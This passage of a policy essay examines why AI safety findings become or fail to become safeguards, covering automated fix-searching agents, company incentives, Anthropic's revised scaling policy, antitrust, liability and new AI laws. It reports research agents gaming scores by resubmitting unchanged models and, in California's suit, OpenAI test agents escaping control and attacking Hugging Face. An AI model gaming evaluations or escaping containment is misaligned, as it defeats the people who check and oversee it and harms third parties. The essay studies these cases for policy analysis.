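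Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and excluded those results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can also look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. This danger is smaller when fixed tests decide whether a method works, as they did here, but those tests only approximate what happens in a product. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model may well go through.

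If the results hold up, they could matter most when testers find faults in trained behaviour shortly before a launch. A product team that can get a promising fix in two days has less reason to delay the repair until after release. A safety team could also report the fault with a tested remedy, which makes the finding easier to accept.

The search for a fix is only part of the delay, however. Suppose a finding takes 26 weeks to become a safeguard: 2 to confirm it, 10 waiting for someone to prioritise it, 6 to find a fix, and 8 to test the fix in the product and release it. Cutting the search from six weeks to two days would shorten the process by about 22%. The wait for a decision would still be the longest stage, and it could grow if agents produced more fixes than managers had time to consider.

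The agents also need someone to recognise the fault and build good tests for it. Before OpenAI had a release test for sycophancy, for example, the agents would have had no score to improve. They also cannot settle whether a companion chatbot should be less warm if that makes its answers safer, or whether a launch should wait another week.

Sometimes the fix is obvious from the start. OpenAI took months to add break reminders to ChatGPT, for example, and automated experiments would not have shortened that delay.

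## Competition, liability and law

A company with an obvious fix may still not ship it, because the fix would cost the company more than it would bring in. This incentive argument has three premises:

- A safeguard costs its developer money, speed or users.
- Much of the harm it would prevent falls on other people.
- Rivals may not adopt it, and may win business as a result.

Safety measures often require more computing power, prevent harm that would fall on others, or put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that skip them. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers increased the computing power needed by nearly a quarter. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell on a different company. A companion chatbot that interrupts long conversations may lose users to one that doesn't.

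Let $B$ be the harm a safeguard prevents and $s$ the share of that harm the company would bear itself, through lawsuits or lost customers. Let $G$ be any extra business the safeguard attracts, $C$ its cost, and $R$ the business it drives to rivals. The company gains from adopting it only if

$$sB + G > C + R$$

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm, of which the company would bear 10%. Adopting it would also lose the company $1 million of business to rivals and attract $0.5 million of new business. The company would gain $1.5 million and give up $3 million, so it leaves the safeguard out, even though the public would benefit. If a law made every rival adopt the safeguard too, the company would lose no business to them, but adoption would still lose it $0.5 million. If liability raised the company's share of the harm to 30%, adoption would pay even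 without such a law.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature, and name standardisation and adoption among the main constraints in those areas.

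The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate their employers' neglect. But the statement about incidents is a shared judgement and gives no count. Preventable incidents can also have causes other than weak incentives, such as a lost report or a fault that nobody was responsible for fixing.

### When safety pays

The argument fails when customers want the safeguard. Bengio and colleagues describe doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. A business that fears an agent will delete its files may pay more for one that won't, so the developer can gain by fixing the fault.

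Safety can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, though he accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is real. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

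Scandal gives companies another reason to act. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic opened its unusually permissive reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks after the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5. In both cases the pressure came after release and depended on somebody outside the company noticing the problem.

If the incentive argument is right, companies will fix faults that annoy or frighten their own customers and neglect those that harm strangers or that nobody can trace to a product. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons are an exception. They mainly protect people who are not customers, they cost money, and few users would notice if they disappeared. Anthropic's own safety policy required them, so a company can overcome weak incentives by committing itself in advance, although it can also withdraw the commitment later.

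### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development or release if a model became dangerous enough to need safeguards that the company did not yet have. Under an exception in the second version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to regulate if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

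Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment. The main reason Anthropic gives is that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

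Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. A single company could not implement some of the safeguards that later thresholds might require. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

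Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain another justification for replacing the old policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger a costly pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. The policy was meant to turn findings into safeguards, but it could discourage the company from accepting those findings.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until it matches them.

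These conditions do not cover a close race with one careless competitor, where a delay would be hardest for Anthropic and perhaps most valuable to everyone else. Even if four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it is only 41%.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which made future agreements between companies harder. He also credits it for saying so openly and in advance. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for breaking its word. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how governments and the industry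 would behave, and that the new commitments still had "some heft".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They remain concerned that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

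Anthropic's record is the critics' best evidence. The company says its old policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The policy therefore helped turn a finding into a safeguard, and rivals followed, at least in writing. Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so it is unknown whether rivals would have paused too.

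Anthropic did slow down nine months after dropping the commitment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

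So a company can accept a competitive disadvantage without a binding promise to do so. But Anthropic alone decided when to slow down and for how long, and it can end the slowdown whenever it likes. Its other new measure is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

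### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

A company that would lose by delaying a model alone could agree with its rivals that they will all delay. Antitrust law makes this difficult because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to postpone better models would deprive customers of them for a time, much as an agreement to limit production would.

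A good motive is not enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. American courts are more lenient towards many joint technical standards and weigh their effects on competition case by case. Companies therefore probably take less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to release it.

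This problem has already reached the courts. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei after he called for slower development in September 2026. Within days, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that this public support was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Similar public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a shared timetable would be. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work need not wait for one.

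Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies that they may warn each other about a jailbreak. A broad exemption would be riskier because companies could also use it to agree to delay an expensive safeguard. A law requiring every developer to wait avoids the problem because companies don't have to agree on anything.

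### Liability and the written record

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, which should give it more reason to fix faults. It can also make the company reluctant to learn about them, because someone suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a report that warned of the fault is strong evidence that the company knew.

Suppose a fault will cause $10 million of harm unless the company repairs it for $3 million. The company has a 20% chance of having to pay for the harm if it never recorded the fault, and a 60% chance if it recorded the fault but did not repair it.

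| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never records the fault | $2 million |
| Records it but does not repair it | $6 million |
| Records and repairs it | $3 million |

Once a company has a record of a fault, repairing it costs less than leaving it, but never looking for the fault costs even less. That changes if courts also treat a failure to look as careless. If this raised the chance of liability for a company that hadn't looked from 20% to 40%, not looking would cost $4 million, and the company would do better to find the fault and repair it. A legal duty to test and keep records also encourages repair, because it removes the cheapest option.

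Under the US federal rules of evidence, people who sue a company generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. This rule lets a company fix a product after an accident without appearing to admit fault, but it doesn't exclude a red team's warning written before the accident.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of liability could deter developers from documenting risks. OpenAI, at least, seemed worried about liability when it testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm linked to advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew its support after a public backlash.

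Limiting companies' liability would make it less risky for them to keep records of safety problems, but it would also weaken their incentive to fix those problems. Protecting companies from liability for testing, but not for failing to act on the results, would preserve more of that incentive. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Both he and Mowshowitz think liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once a catastrophe's costs exceed that amount.

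### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, misled the public about its precautions, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

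The court has not yet decided whether the state's allegations are true or whether OpenAI broke the law. It would also have to decide how much OpenAI could have foreseen. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A general warning is weaker evidence than a report of the specific vulnerability the agents later used.

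The state is using OpenAI's past statements against it, which shows why a company might fear its own records. Withholding records is also risky. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court has not decided that point either.

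California is relying on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one that lets public bodies have a public nuisance stopped. If it wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors models during testing. Most of the new laws on AI do not provide for such a direct order to fix a fault.

### Duties to publish and duties to fix

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues observed that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026. The details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the details of the White House accord come from Reuters.

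| Rule | Status | Main duties | Step of uptake it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Reporting |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Reporting |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Checking that safeguards exist and last |
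| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Producing and shipping a fix |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor | Taking responsibility, and checking |

A developer can meet every requirement of the New York law listed in the table and still leave a particular fault unrepaired. Reporting an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days informs the authorities sooner, but it doesn't mean an engineer is working on the problem. Publication can still help indirectly, since employees, customers and courts can compare what a company promised with what it did.

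California goes a little further because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the framework they publish. But each developer writes its own framework, so one that promises less has less to comply with. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic addresses these legal requirements in a separate compliance document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable in this way.

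The European rules come closest to requiring companies to fix the faults that researchers find. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, and a code of practice explains how they can show they have done so. But this duty leaves room for argument about which faults matter and how much reduction is enough.

Audits could catch the gap between policy and practice described earlier if auditors can inspect records of what staff did. They would be less useful if they only confirmed that the required documents existed. The six companies in the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until the end of December to appoint auditors. But minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

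These laws also cover only a small part of what safety researchers find. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion, or fails to mention a crisis line, falls far below that threshold. For such findings, consumer protection law and ordinary lawsuits probably matter more.

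### What official warnings achieve

Evidence from medicine suggests that official warnings have mixed effects when they don't order anyone to remove the danger. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration, covering 16 drugs or drug classes. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none.

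Warnings about a specific drug were followed by particularly large falls in its use. Advice to monitor patients more closely, for example with laboratory tests, produced only modest and short-lived increases in monitoring. Doctors seem to find it easier to stop prescribing a drug than to take on a continuing task. Repeated warnings tended to have larger effects that took longer to appear. They discouraged doctors from starting new patients on a drug more than they led existing patients to stop.

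Warnings meant for one group of patients often also reduced use of the drug in others, some of whom may have needed it. About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants, so the results may not apply equally to other medicines. Few of the studies looked closely at how doctors and patients made their decisions.

A public notice about an AI model could similarly persuade businesses to stop using it, especially if they can easily switch to another. It would probably do less to make them test every new version. The comparison fits the developer less well, because the developer can repair a product for all its users at once. The developer would find it harder to ignore a notice that names the fault and sets a date for retesting than a general warning, because anyone could then see whether the fault was still there.
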